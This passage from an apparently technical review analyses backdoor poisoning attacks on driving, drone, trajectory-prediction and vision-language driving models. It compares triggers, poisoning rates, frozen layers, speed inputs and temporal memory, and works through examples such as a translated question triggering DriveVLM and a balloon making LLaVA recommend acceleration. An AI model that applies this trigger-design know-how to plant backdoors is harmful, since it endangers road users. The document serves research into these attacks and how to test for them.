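However, in the gaze experiments by Du and colleagues, where the output is continuous, the warp trigger brought predictions closest to the attacker's target on MobileNetV1, the smallest of the three networks, and left them furthest from it on the deepest. Small networks can also learn simple visible triggers very well, as the racing network with three convolutional layers did. Capacity probably matters when the trigger is hard to detect and the network is barely large enough to learn it. DroNet's 320,000 weights are likely enough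 to learn a constant bright patch, but there is no comparable evidence for a faint pattern.

Larger networks can be harder to attack when the attacker has no access to training. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* compares two steering networks, adapted to choose between left, straight and right, by how much an attacker must change an image to force any chosen answer. It measures the change as the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 0.82 was enough on every image for the network with 25 million parameters, while the network with 467 million needed 121. Spread evenly over a 128-by-128-pixel colour image, these are changes of about 1 and 139 brightness levels out of 255. The paper conjectures that the second network's complexity made it more robust.

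This doesn't conflict with the capacity explanation for backdoors. A network has to learn a backdoor during training, so greater capacity may help an attacker who plants one, even if it hinders an attacker who perturbs images later.

Parameter counts are also a poor measure of capacity in steering networks. The network with 467 million parameters is a version of the NVIDIA design, whose original has about 250,000. The two have the same convolutional filters. In the original, the first three layers move their filters two pixels at a time, which shrinks the picture. The larger version apparently moves them one pixel at a time, so a 128-by-128 image still measures 112 by 112 when it reaches the first dense layer. That layer then needs

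$$112 \times 112 \times 64 \times 582 \approx 467 \text{ million}$$

weights to connect 64 filter maps to 582 units. Almost all of the extra parameters come from keeping the picture large and have little to do with how many visual features the network can recognise.

### Image size and pooling

Image size and network size are also hard to separate in the traffic-sign experiment. Averaged over the trigger settings, ResNet-50's lead over the shallow network was 26 percentage points on 100-pixel images and about 6 on 224-pixel ones. Larger images may have made the hidden picture easier to detect, but they also enlarged the shallow network. If each of its two pooling layers halves the image's width and height, the first dense layer receives filter maps of 25 by 25 values from the small images and 56 by 56 from the large ones, so that layer needs about five times as many weights for the large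 images.

ResNet-50 helps separate the two effects. In its standard form, it averages each final filter map into a single value, so larger images don't add weights. The attack's success rate still rose from an average of 93% to 98%. Resolution therefore seems to matter on its own, but without repeated training runs, we can't tell how much of the five-point gain might be chance.

The share of the image that the trigger covers is less likely to explain the differences. A hidden picture 100 pixels wide fills a 100-pixel image but only a fifth of a 224-pixel one, yet all three networks responded to it more reliably in the larger image, possibly because many of the original photographs are small. Enlarging them makes the sign smoother, and a fine pattern may stand out more against a smooth background.

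Input resolution doesn't explain how the lane detectors rank in vulnerability. LaneATT takes images of 640 by 360 pixels and UltraFast takes images of 800 by 288, so both receive 230,400 pixels. Yet with redrawn annotations, the cones rotated LaneATT's lanes the most and UltraFast's the least. PolyLaneNet receives only a quarter as many pixels, but its lanes rotated almost as much as LaneATT's. A pair of traffic cones is probably large enough to stay visible when the image is shrunk. Losing pixels should matter more for small or faint triggers.

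Abad and colleagues found that the size of the visible square affected the attack's success more than the poisoning rate did. The comparison is reasonably fair because they quadrupled both the square's area, by doubling its width from 4% to 8% of the image, and the poisoning rate, from 0.5% to 2%. In one setting with 1% poisoning, widening the square from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%. On handwritten digits, the same change could raise the success rate on AlexNet from about 10% to as much as 80%.

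That 10% is probably just the base rate. Abad and colleagues measure success on the whole test set, which has ten classes, so about a tenth of the images already belong to the target class.

Because of these thresholds, the size of the trigger can determine whether one network looks more vulnerable than another. With a 6% square, AlexNet looks immune to an attack that in some settings works well on other networks, but with an 8% square it may look only somewhat more resistant. The square's position has similar effects. On a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, a square in a corner usually failed on all four networks, but one in the middle worked. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in the corners. A comparison of driving networks that uses only one patch in one place could easily fall on either side of such a threshold.

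### Pre-training and frozen layers

Patch size hardly mattered in the racing game, where a patch of three by three pixels was enough. Pre-training may explain the difference. Abad and colleagues started from networks already trained to classify everyday photographs and froze most of the weights during further training, so a frozen filter that barely responded to a small square could not become more sensitive to it. The racing network learned its task from the poisoned demonstrations, so its early filters could presumably adapt to the patch.

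Freezing also explains AlexNet's resistance better than capacity does. For VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, Abad and colleagues retrained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. AlexNet has no batch-normalisation layers, and when the researchers retrained only its last layer, the attack almost never worked. It began to work once they unfroze all three dense layers, the setup they used for the main comparison.

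With ten classes, those three layers contain about 55 million weights, while the retrained parts of VGG-19 contain only about 52,000. AlexNet was harder to attack despite having roughly a thousand times as many adjustable weights, so the number of weights available to store the trigger can't be what protected it. Their location is a more likely reason. VGG-19's batch-normalisation layers sit throughout the network, so training could strengthen a weak response to the square at every stage. AlexNet's adjustable weights all came after the convolutional layers, by which point a weak response might already have been lost.

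This explanation is an inference from the designs, and Abad and colleagues did not test it separately. They do conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when a network is trained from scratch. That is plausible, but their evidence comes mainly from unfreezing AlexNet step by step, and they did not compare all four networks with and without pre-training.

If they are right, the original NVIDIA network and DroNet would be more vulnerable than a large pre-trained network with a few new layers on top, because all of their weights can adapt to the driving data. The landing-pad classifier may be of the second kind, since standard VGG16 also lacks batch normalisation. If Ahmari and colleagues kept the convolutional layers frozen, the classifier would resemble AlexNet, and a low success rate would be less surprising. However, their poisoning rate was far higher than any that Abad and colleagues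 tested.

Frozen layers seem to hinder invisible triggers even more than visible ones. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the best success rates Abad and colleagues measured were 99% for the coloured square, 90% for a faint pattern computed separately for each image, and 59% for a warp. At 0.5%, the faint pattern reached at most 50% and the warp 12%. Success rates for both also varied greatly between networks. The warp was very precise in the gaze experiments, but there the attackers controlled the training procedure. A network's apparent resistance to invisible triggers may therefore depend as much on who trains it, and which layers they retrain, as on its architecture.

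### The output head

A network's output head, the last part, which turns internal features into an answer, may explain some of the difference in vulnerability, but not all of it. To move a lane in UltraFast, a trigger has to change the winning position in many separate rows, whereas in PolyLaneNet a change in a few coefficients bends the whole curve. UltraFast should therefore be more resistant, and the results with redrawn annotations fit that expectation. But when the attack turned left bends into right ones, UltraFast's rotation was larger, at 30.3 degrees compared with 21.5 for PolyLaneNet.

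The head can also affect the measured angle without affecting the backdoor. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* defines the predicted direction by a line from the car to the far end of the detected lane. If a false lane curves steadily away from a straight road, a line to its midpoint deviates about half as much as a line to its end. Two networks could therefore learn the same false curve but receive different scores because one traces the lane further.

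The lane detectors differ in their convolutional layers and input sizes as well as their heads, so even a stable ranking would not isolate the head's effect. Isolating it would require attaching different heads to the same convolutional layers and poisoning them with the same data. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* has two versions of one network that would suit this comparison, one that chooses a direction and one that outputs a steering angle, but it tested only perturbations on them.

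For steering, such an experiment would need to report the attack error as well as a success rate, because a numerical output can fall partway between the normal steering and the target and still count as a success if the tolerance is wide.

### Clean accuracy as a warning sign

Developers already measure a network's ordinary accuracy, so it would be useful if accuracy also predicted vulnerability. The best test of this is on trajectory prediction. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) attacks networks that receive past vehicle positions and a road map rather than images. The trigger is a small change in the recent path of a nearby vehicle, and it is meant to make the network mispredict where that vehicle will go.

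They designed each attack on a different network from the one they attacked, as an outsider would have to. An attack counts as successful if the backdoored network's error on a triggered scene exceeds that of a cleanly trained network by more than one metre. The clean network serves as a control, but this criterion measures harm rather than how close the prediction comes to the attacker's target. The table shows four networks on the Argoverse driving dataset at a poisoning rate of 5%, with clean error averaged over all points of the predicted path. Each range covers attacks designed on three different networks.

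| Network | Clean error before poisoning | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.66 m | 91.0% | 90.9–91.1% |
| MMTransformer | 0.70 m | 78.8% | 77.9–80.0% |
| LaneGCN | 0.71 m | 87.0% | 83.7–89.2% |
| TNT | 0.95 m | 88.8% | 87.4–90.7% |

The most accurate network and the least accurate one were the two easiest to attack. MMTransformer and LaneGCN had almost the same clean error, but their attack success rates differed by 8 percentage points. Clean error therefore did not reliably predict vulnerability among these four networks, though four are too few to rule out a weak relationship. The order of LaneGCN and TNT is uncertain because their ranges overlap.

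The gap between two networks can depend heavily on which part of the prediction one measures. On a second dataset, nuScenes, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 77% of the time against LaPred and 74% against PGP when they averaged the error over the whole path. When they used only the last predicted point, the rates were 93% and 83%. The gap grew from 3 to 10 percentage points, although the attacks and the one-metre threshold were the same.

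It is unclear from the published numbers whether the order holds as the attack grows stronger. The paper gives success rates for one to four attacking vehicles and for poisoning rates from 5% to 50%, but the two sets of figures are identical for all four networks. Two different experiments are unlikely to produce the same 16 percentages, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to how vulnerable an image classifier is. In the traffic-sign experiment, the shallow network and VGG-16 classified 96.96% and 97.07% of clean images correctly before poisoning. After poisoning, the hidden stop sign succeeded on 100-pixel images about 67% of the time on the shallow network and 92% on VGG-16. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, ResNet-152 was more accurate than VGG-19 (97% against 93%), but VGG-19 was easier to attack.

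The trajectory results also give a reason not to rank whole families of networks by vulnerability. HiVT was the most vulnerable of the four networks and MMTransformer the least, with a gap of 12 percentage points, yet both are transformers, which use attention to weight each part of the input. *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023) compares vision transformers with convolutional networks under several triggers. A similar study of driving networks would need more than one network of each kind, because the choice of network within a family could easily change the result by 12 points.

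## Do speed, route commands or language inputs explain the differences?

Nobody appears to have published the test that would show whether speed or route commands explain the differences. It would remove, freeze or shuffle one of these inputs in a backdoored driving or drone network and then measure the attack again. The available evidence on these two inputs comes from the design of the networks and from experiments on untampered ones. There is more evidence on language. A text input can carry its own trigger, and in one study the wording of the attacker's target answer mattered more than the choice of model.

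### A network with a speed input and four branches

A camera image doesn't show which way a car should go at a junction. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, therefore trained networks on the driver's intention as well as the image and the action. One of their two designs feeds this intention in as a route command alongside the image, but nothing forces the network to use it. The other uses the command to switch between separate output branches.

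*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the simulator of the same name, used the branched design. Convolutional layers followed by dense ones turn a 200-by-88-pixel image into 512 features. A small separate module turns the car's speed, the only measurement this network receives, into 128 more. The network joins the two sets of features, mixes them in a shared layer and passes the result to one of four branches, which sets steering, throttle and brake. The branches correspond to the commands "follow the lane", "go straight", "turn left" and "turn right".

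Speed supplies a fifth of the joined features, but that share is a poor measure of its influence, because training sets the weight on each feature. Going by the published layer sizes, the speed input accounts for roughly 100,000 of the network's weights, or 3% of about 3.5 million. If adding speed changed how easily this network learned a backdoor, the extra capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

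The route command could matter more, because each branch learns only from frames recorded under its own command. If an attacker poisons only "follow the lane" frames, the shared layers may learn to detect the trigger, but the left-turn branch is never trained on an example that links the trigger to the attacker's target. The backdoor might then work on open road and fail at junctions.

The training method could also help an attacker who targets a rare command. Both teams filled each training batch with equal numbers of samples per command. With four commands, right turns that made up 5% of the recording would make up 25% of every batch. An attacker who poisoned 1% of all frames, all of them right turns, would control 5% of each batch and 20% of the right-turn branch's training data. A poisoning rate for the whole dataset would therefore understate the attacker's influence. This is inferred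 from the design, as neither team studied backdoors.

### Could speed dilute the trigger?

An auxiliary input may weaken a visual backdoor. A network that relies heavily on speed, for example, relies less on the camera, so a pattern in the image would have less control over the output. Alternatively, the extra input may leave the visual trigger's effect intact and give the attacker a second input in which to place a trigger.

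The best support for dilution comes from untampered path planners. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested networks on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The VAD planner missed the human driver's path by an average of 1.25 metres without the car's own motion data and 0.37 metres with it. A small network that received the motion data and a driving command, but no images, missed by 0.35 metres. Giving the motion-aware VAD blank images hardly worsened its planning, but changing its speed input altered the path a great deal.

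A planner that can drive with blank images can still learn to respond to a visual trigger. It did not need to rely on the camera in training because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so continuing the current motion is usually a good answer. On a poisoned frame, however, the car's motion would predict the ordinary path while the false label showed a different one, so the network could reduce its error only by using the trigger.

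It is more plausible that a speed input dilutes the trigger's influence in a clean-label attack, because speed may already predict much of the recorded action. In the racing game that Kalra and colleagues poisoned, a speed reading would probably have given the network some of the information it took from the patch. The same clean-label poisoning might therefore work less well on a network that receives speed than on one that doesn't, even if false labels worked equally well on both.

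Not all driving models rely heavily on speed, either. In 2024, *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* set the speed input of another untampered model to 0 or 10 metres per second while keeping the scene the same. The car still avoided obstacles after accelerating. Editing the planned route and the stated colour of a traffic light also changed its driving. Making the same edits to a backdoored network's inputs, with and without the trigger, would come close to the missing test.

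### What a linear output cannot cancel

A small model shows how the way speed enters a network could affect an attack. It is reasoning with invented values, not a measurement. Let $v$ be the speed and let $t$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the road, suppose the steering output is

$$f = a\,v + b\,t + c$$

Clean frames have $t = 0$, so they fix $a$ and $c$, and only $b$ is left for the poisoned frames to determine. The attacker wants the same output $y_T$ at every speed. The best choice of $b$ makes the average output correct, which leaves an error of

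$$f - y_T = a\,(v - \bar v)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average speed on triggered frames. With $a = 0.02$ rad per metre per second and speeds that vary with a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, the output keeps a spread of 0.10 rad, or nearly 6 degrees. No value of $b$ can reduce it.

If the speeds follow a bell curve, the attack error is about 0.08 rad. The attack succeeds on 68% of triggered frames at a tolerance of 0.1 rad, on 8% at 0.01 rad and on practically all at the 30 degrees that Costales and colleagues used. A study with a tolerance that wide could not detect an effect of speed.

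Letting training adjust $a$ as well barely helps the attacker. If a fraction $p$ of frames is poisoned and speeds have the same distribution on clean and poisoned frames, the least-squares solution shrinks $a$ to $(1-p)\,a$. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the spread on triggered frames falls only from 0.10 to 0.095 rad.

A nonlinear unit can remove the spread completely. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If speed reaches the output through such a unit, and the trigger can push that unit below zero, the output becomes (with $c = 0$)

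$$f = \max(0,\; a\,v - M\,t) + y_T\,t$$

Without the trigger this is still $a\,v$. With the trigger, the first term is zero as long as $M$ exceeds $a$ times the highest speed, and the output is exactly $y_T$. For speeds up to 40 metres per second, $M$ only has to exceed 0.8.

The networks that Codevilla and colleagues built have units of this kind after every hidden layer and combine speed with the image features several layers before the output. They could therefore learn the switch, unlike a network that added speed only in its final weighted sum. Whether they learn it probably depends on the poisoned data. If the triggered frames cover many speeds and all have the same target, any remaining influence of speed reduces the network's accuracy. If the frames all come from cars moving at about the same speed, the plain sum fits them just as well, and the attack would become less precise at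 other speeds.

Researchers could test how a trigger interacts with the speed input using an existing backdoored network. They would show it triggered images with a range of realistic speeds and plot its steering output against speed. A slope near zero means that the trigger overrides the speed input, while a slope similar to the one on clean images means that the trigger's effect is added to that of speed.

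### Speed or posture as the trigger

The direct evidence that attackers can use non-camera inputs as triggers comes from other kinds of controller. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, a 2023 paper on controllers without cameras, uses a trigger that combines the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. The attacker drives the vehicle ahead and brakes hard, which is meant to make the backdoored car accelerate into it. The earlier *Stop-and-Go* attack also based its triggers on traffic physics. Such an attacker needs no access to the car's sensors after training, because driving in a certain way produces the readings that trigger the backdoor.

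Robot-arm networks are a closer parallel because they combine camera images, a language instruction and the arm's joint positions. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's initial joint position as the trigger and claims that this is more stable and harder to notice than a visual trigger. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) builds on it, but gives the network a slightly altered initial position at every step of a poisoned episode, wherever the arm really is. The attacker must therefore control the position input, which is a much stronger assumption than placing an object in view.

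For a driving network, speed seems better suited than a route command to carry a trigger. Speed can take unusual values or combine with a visual pattern in many ways. The network in the CARLA paper accepts only four commands, all of which occur in ordinary driving, so a command alone would make a conspicuous trigger. A command could still be one condition of a trigger. For example, a roadside object could activate the backdoor only when the command is to turn right.

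### When the question carries the trigger

Vision-language models take camera images and a question as input and answer in words, for instance by recommending an action. Another part of the driving system then has to turn that answer into control signals. Researchers count an attack as successful when the attacker's text appears in the answer. These success rates can't be compared with those for steering-angle attacks, which depend on how much error in the angle is allowed.

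Wang and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of an auxiliary input from that of the camera. Their attack, GLA, combines graffiti on buildings with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. They attacked two sizes of DriveVLM, with 235 million and 769 million parameters, and also poisoned each with only one half of the trigger. For comparison, they tried three older image triggers: a fixed patch, a faint overlay and an invisible pattern hidden in the image's frequencies. The table shows attack success rates when 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the training data was poisoned.

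| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |
| Translated question only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Graffiti and translated question | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |
| Fixed patch | 20%, 25%, 40% | 30%, 35%, 45% |
| Faint overlay | 60%, 90%, 95% | 50%, 70%, 75% |
| Invisible pattern | 35%, 50%, 75% | 60%, 65%, 70% |

The translated question accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Adding graffiti raised the average success rate from 85% to 87% on the smaller model and lowered it from 95% to 90% on the larger one. That 90% is an average over all three poisoning rates, although the abstract links it to a poisoning rate of 10%. At 10%, the combined attack succeeded every time on both models.

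Small differences in the table mean little. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if each came from only 20 test cases. If so, 95% and 75% differ by four cases. The gap between text and graffiti is far too large to dismiss as a result of so few test cases.

These results do not show that language inputs always have the most influence. Translation changes almost every word of the question, while graffiti covers part of a wall in a scene that six cameras record. The faint overlay, which changes a whole image, did nearly as well as the translated question on the smaller model. Training also left the vision encoder (the part that turns images into features) frozen, which would make a small visual trigger less effective, as it seems to have done in the image classifiers that Abad and colleagues studied. *FlowHijack* (2026) describes robot models as mostly driven by vision and only weakly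 sensitive to subtle changes of wording. That is compatible with the translation result, since translating a whole question is not a subtle change.

False activations were rare. On average, the combined attack produced the target text on 0.19% of clean samples with the smaller model and on none with the larger one. The graffiti-only versions averaged 0.86% and 2.05%, respectively. Wang and colleagues argue that graffiti makes the combined trigger more specific, but the gain was small on the smaller model, where the rate fell from 0.36% for text alone to 0.19%, and there was no gain on the larger model.

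The more important test would be to run the jointly poisoned models with only one half of the trigger at a time. Each single-trigger result in the table comes from a model poisoned with that trigger alone, so it measures how easily the model learns graffiti or translation and doesn't establish whether the combined backdoor needs both. If translation alone activates the combined backdoor, anyone who asks the car a question in that language could set it off. The same question applies to *AttackVLA* (2025), which pairs an object with a phrase to control a robot.

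### Language in the answer

Text also matters when the trigger is purely visual. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), Ni, Ye and colleagues made two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, recommend sudden braking or acceleration when a particular object was in view. In their attack, BadVLMDriver, the attacker trains the model. They used 3,000 images to which an image-editing model had added a trigger object, plus the 3,000 originals with their ordinary answers. Half of the training samples were therefore poisoned, although a weight in the loss also determined how much those samples influenced training.

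| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 89.5% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Football | 70.5% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 70.1% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 64.7% |

The backdoor falsely activated on at most 3.7% of clean images. The attack also worked on real photographs, with LLaVA-1.5 recommending acceleration for 92 of 100 pictures of people holding a red balloon.

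The acceleration results are more convincing than the braking results because few clean models would recommend sudden acceleration towards a pedestrian with a balloon. A clean model may well recommend braking when a football appears in the road, and the false activation rate doesn't correct for this because it is measured on images without the object.

The wording of the training answers had a large effect. In the main version, a language model rewrote the victim model's answer to each image so that it recommended the target action. When Ni and colleagues instead used one fixed sentence as the answer for every triggered image, the football trigger's success rate for braking rose from 70.5% to 95.0%, but the false activation rate rose from 1.1% to 64.7%. The gap between the two rates, which is a better measure of the trigger's effect than the success rate alone, fell from 69 to 30 percentage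 points. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to the fixed sentence and produced it whether or not the football was there.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, compare answer texts more cleanly. Their trigger is a faint reflection of an object, such as a bicycle, laid over the front camera's image. The backdoored model delays its answer to the question by first producing a long, irrelevant passage. They poisoned 10% of the images and tried two openings for this passage, one promising a funny story and one announcing that the model needed an update. The table averages the success rates over six reflected objects.

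| Model | Funny story | Model update |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 5.3% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-Adapter, 7 billion parameters | 21.0% | 33.9% |

On average, the two models were almost equally vulnerable with the update message, but LLaMA-Adapter looked four times as vulnerable as Qwen2-VL with the story. The trigger and the poisoning rate were the same, so a ranking based on either message alone would reflect the attacker's choice of text as well as the network. Vulnerability also differed greatly between objects. With the update message, a reflected car activated the backdoor in Qwen2-VL 46% of the time and a reflected motorbike 12%.

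This attack succeeded more often with more poisoned data. On LLaMA-Adapter with a bicycle reflection, the success rate rose from 2.9% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 70.9% at 20%. However, the published results for the two messages, including the answer-quality scores, are identical at 5%, 15% and 20% and differ only at 10%, so at least some of these figures may be copying errors. The study also reports no false activation rate, so it is unclear how often the backdoored models produced the long passage without a reflection.

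### Separating the input from the larger network

Comparing a camera-only network with a vision-language model would confuse the effect of language with the effects of size, pre-training and frozen layers. Even comparing the two DriveVLM models, which share the same type of vision encoder but have language parts of different sizes, doesn't establish the effect of size. The larger model learned the translated question better but the graffiti worse. The faint overlay also worked less well on it, while the fixed patch and the invisible pattern worked better on average. A larger language part evidently doesn't make every trigger easier to learn.

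Ni and colleagues updated the language part of LLaVA-1.5 during training but kept MiniGPT-4's fixed, and they think this helped LLaVA-1.5 learn the association. LLaVA-1.5's average success rate was about 74%, compared with 67% for MiniGPT-4. The models differ in other ways too, so the seven-point gap can't be attributed to the language part alone.

A better experiment would keep the network the same and change only the information it receives. The CARLA design would suit this well. Researchers could train four versions on the same poisoned frames, repeating each training run several times:

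| Version | Speed module | Speed it receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | none |
| B | present | the true speed |
| C | present | the same constant on every frame |
| D | present | the speed from a randomly chosen other frame |

B and D have the same number of weights and receive the same range of speeds, but only B's speeds match the images, so a difference in attack error between them would show the effect of useful speed information. A difference between A and C would show the effect of the extra module itself. Codevilla and colleagues left speed out of the network for their small robotic truck because its speed estimates were too noisy, so a version without speed is realistic.

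The experiment should use both false and clean labels, because dilution seems more likely with clean ones. Freezing or shuffling version B's speed input only after training would also test whether the finished backdoor depends on speed, as distinct from whether speed made it easier to learn.

To test the effect of route commands, researchers could show the same triggered image to each of the four branches. They would need a cleanly trained network as a control, because some manoeuvres are easier to disrupt even without a backdoor. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on simulated roads to mislead unpoisoned driving networks. Right turns were the easiest to disrupt and driving straight was the hardest, apparently in part because the networks mistook the lines for a kerb or barrier like those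 they encountered on left turns. If a backdoor seemed to work best under the "turn right" command, the same weakness might be part of the reason.

The equivalent test for language would give one model the same poisoned images with informative questions, with one constant question and with questions shuffled between images. For models that learned the combined trigger, the test should measure attack success separately for the visual trigger, the text trigger and both together. Repeating the test with a larger language part and the same vision encoder would show how much of any difference comes from the language part's size.

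## Do temporal features explain the differences?

Temporal features probably affect which triggers work, and how long their effect lasts, more than whether a network can learn a backdoor. A network that averages over time responds weakly to a brief trigger, but it can be trained to respond strongly. Memory also lets an attacker use a sequence of events as the trigger. This conclusion rests on partial evidence. The closest experiments on memory use lists of vehicle positions and speeds instead of camera images. *BadDreamer* uses camera images, but it has no single-frame version for comparison.

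### Three ways to combine frames

The simplest method, frame stacking, feeds the last few frames into the network together, as if they were one image with extra colour channels. The first layer has separate weights for each frame, so the network can compare frames and see how the scene is moving. Suppose a network stacks four frames and responds to a trigger with strength

$$r = w_1 t_1 + w_2 t_2 + w_3 t_3 + w_4 t_4$$

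where $t_i$ is 1 if frame $i$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and frame 4 is the newest. If every poisoned example has the trigger in all four frames, training only determines the sum of the weights. With equal weights, a trigger in one frame would then have a quarter of its full effect.

The attacker's data can easily rule out equal weights. In continuous footage, a trigger appears in the newest frame first. If the false labels start at that moment, the network has to respond fully when only $t_4$ is 1, so $w_4$ must be 1. The next stacks contain the trigger in two, three and four frames but have the same target, so the other weights must be zero. The network then responds only to the newest frame, as a single-frame network would.

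Attention over time gives each frame a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Attention doesn't necessarily dilute a brief trigger if the network has been trained to score triggered frames highly. Four frames with equal scores each get a weight of 25%, but if the trigger raises one frame's score by 3, that frame's weight rises to 87%.

A recurrent network carries a memory $h$ from one frame to the next. In a simple version, the memory is a running average:

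$$h_k = 0.8\,h_{k-1} + 0.2\,x_k$$

Let $x_k$ be 1 when the trigger is in view and 0 otherwise. If the memory starts empty, the trigger reaches $1 - 0.8^n$ of its full effect after $n$ consecutive frames in view.

| Frames with the trigger | Share of full effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 10 | 89% |

This protects only against short exposures. At 20 frames per second, ten frames take half a second. The memory also fades slowly, so after three triggered frames the effect falls from 49% to 39%, then 31%, then 25%. Added up over all later frames, a one-frame trigger contributes

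$$0.2\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = 1$$

which is the same total as in a network without memory. At constant speed and small steering angles, a car's change of heading depends roughly on the sum of its steering over time. A one-frame trigger could therefore turn the car by about the same angle in both cases, only more gradually with memory, unless the network corrected its course in the meantime.

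### How training can remove the delay

The running average delays the attack only if the output is proportional to $h$. Suppose the attacker's labels demand the target action from the first triggered frame. The network can meet this demand with units that amplify the memory and then level off, for example

$$\text{output} = \min(1,\; 5h)$$

One triggered frame gives $h = 0.2$ and an output of 1, so the delay is gone. However, after a long exposure, the output stays at 1 for seven frames once the trigger disappears. A network whose output depends only on $h$ can't easily avoid this, because $h$ passes through the same values when the trigger arrives and when it leaves.

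A learned gate is more flexible. Gated recurrent units, a common type of recurrent layer, replace the fixed 0.2 with a number $z_k$ between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the new frame and the memory:

$$h_k = (1 - z_k)\,h_{k-1} + z_k\,x_k$$

If the trigger pushes $z_k$ to 0.95, a single frame produces 95% of the full effect. If the gate then nearly closes, with $z_k = 0.02$, 78% of the full effect remains after ten more frames without the trigger. The mechanism that lets a network retain information about a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car could therefore also let a briefly visible trigger have a lasting effect on the network's actions. Whether a network learns such a gate depends on how long the trigger and the false labels last in the poisoned data.

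### Networks that copy their last action

Past frames can also make a network worse at ordinary driving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, call the cause the copycat problem. A driver's action is usually almost identical to the one before it, so a network that repeats the previous action makes few errors on recorded data. When a recorded car waits at a red light, for example, copying is wrong only at the moment the driver sets off. But a network that relied on copying would never set off when it controlled the car, because its own previous action would always be to wait. The network can infer past actions from how the scene moves between frames, so it can copy them even if they aren't given as an input.

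Wen and colleagues trained networks by behavioural cloning on recordings from the CARLA simulator. One version received only the current image, and another also received six past frames. A third also received the past frames, but its training gave extra weight to moments when the driver's action changed. The table shows the share of test routes each version completed in dense traffic.

| Speed input | Current frame only | With past frames | Past frames, extra weight on changes |
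|---|---|---|---|
| Given | 42.7% | 33.0% | 43.4% |
| Withheld | 9.2% | 25.7% | 36.8% |

Past frames clearly helped in the second row, where the network had no speed input and needed them to work out how fast the vehicle was moving. The harm in the first row is less certain because the 42.7% figure has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, but a more detailed measurement supports it. When speed was available, the network with past frames made larger errors than the single-frame network when the driver's action changed, and smaller errors the rest of the time.

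The action also has to change when a trigger appears. If the copying habit worked like the running average, with 80% of each action coming from the previous one and 20% from the new image, it would delay the attacker's action and then prolong it. With a target of 0.8 rad, three triggered frames would bring the steering from 0 to 0.39 rad, and three frames after the trigger disappeared, the steering would still be at 0.20 rad.

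This prediction could change depending on how the attacker poisons the data. Suppose the attacker takes recordings of a car going straight, adds the trigger and changes the steering labels to a hard right. The images still show a car going straight, so copying gives the wrong answer on every poisoned frame. The network can reduce its error on these frames only by using the trigger, so it should learn to respond to it promptly. Once the car actually turns, the frames show a turn, and copying would favour continuing it. This kind of poisoning might therefore cause little delay but still prolong the turn.

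A clean-label attack would work differently, because the recorded driver really did turn. If the turn lasts 20 frames with nearly constant steering, the network can predict the steering in every frame except the first by copying it from the previous frame. The trigger helps on only one poisoned frame in 20, and the bend in the road may already explain the turn in that frame. Copying would thus be another obstacle to clean-label attacks on steering.

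Methods that discourage a network from copying its previous actions could help an attacker. Wen and colleagues train a small network to predict each action from the previous ones, then give more weight to frames where it fails. A frame with an isolated false label would get this extra weight. Suppose that 1% of frames are poisoned and that training gives five times the usual weight to the 10% of frames with the largest prediction errors. If those include all the poisoned frames, the poisoned share of the total weight rises from 1% to 3.6%. Wen and colleagues warn that their method could overweight noisy labels, although this did not happen in their experiments.

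*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different remedy. A first module estimates the action from the newest frame alone, and the main network receives this estimate along with all the frames. The estimate gives the network an easier shortcut than copying. A trigger in the newest frame could also affect the main network through this estimate, undiluted by earlier frames.

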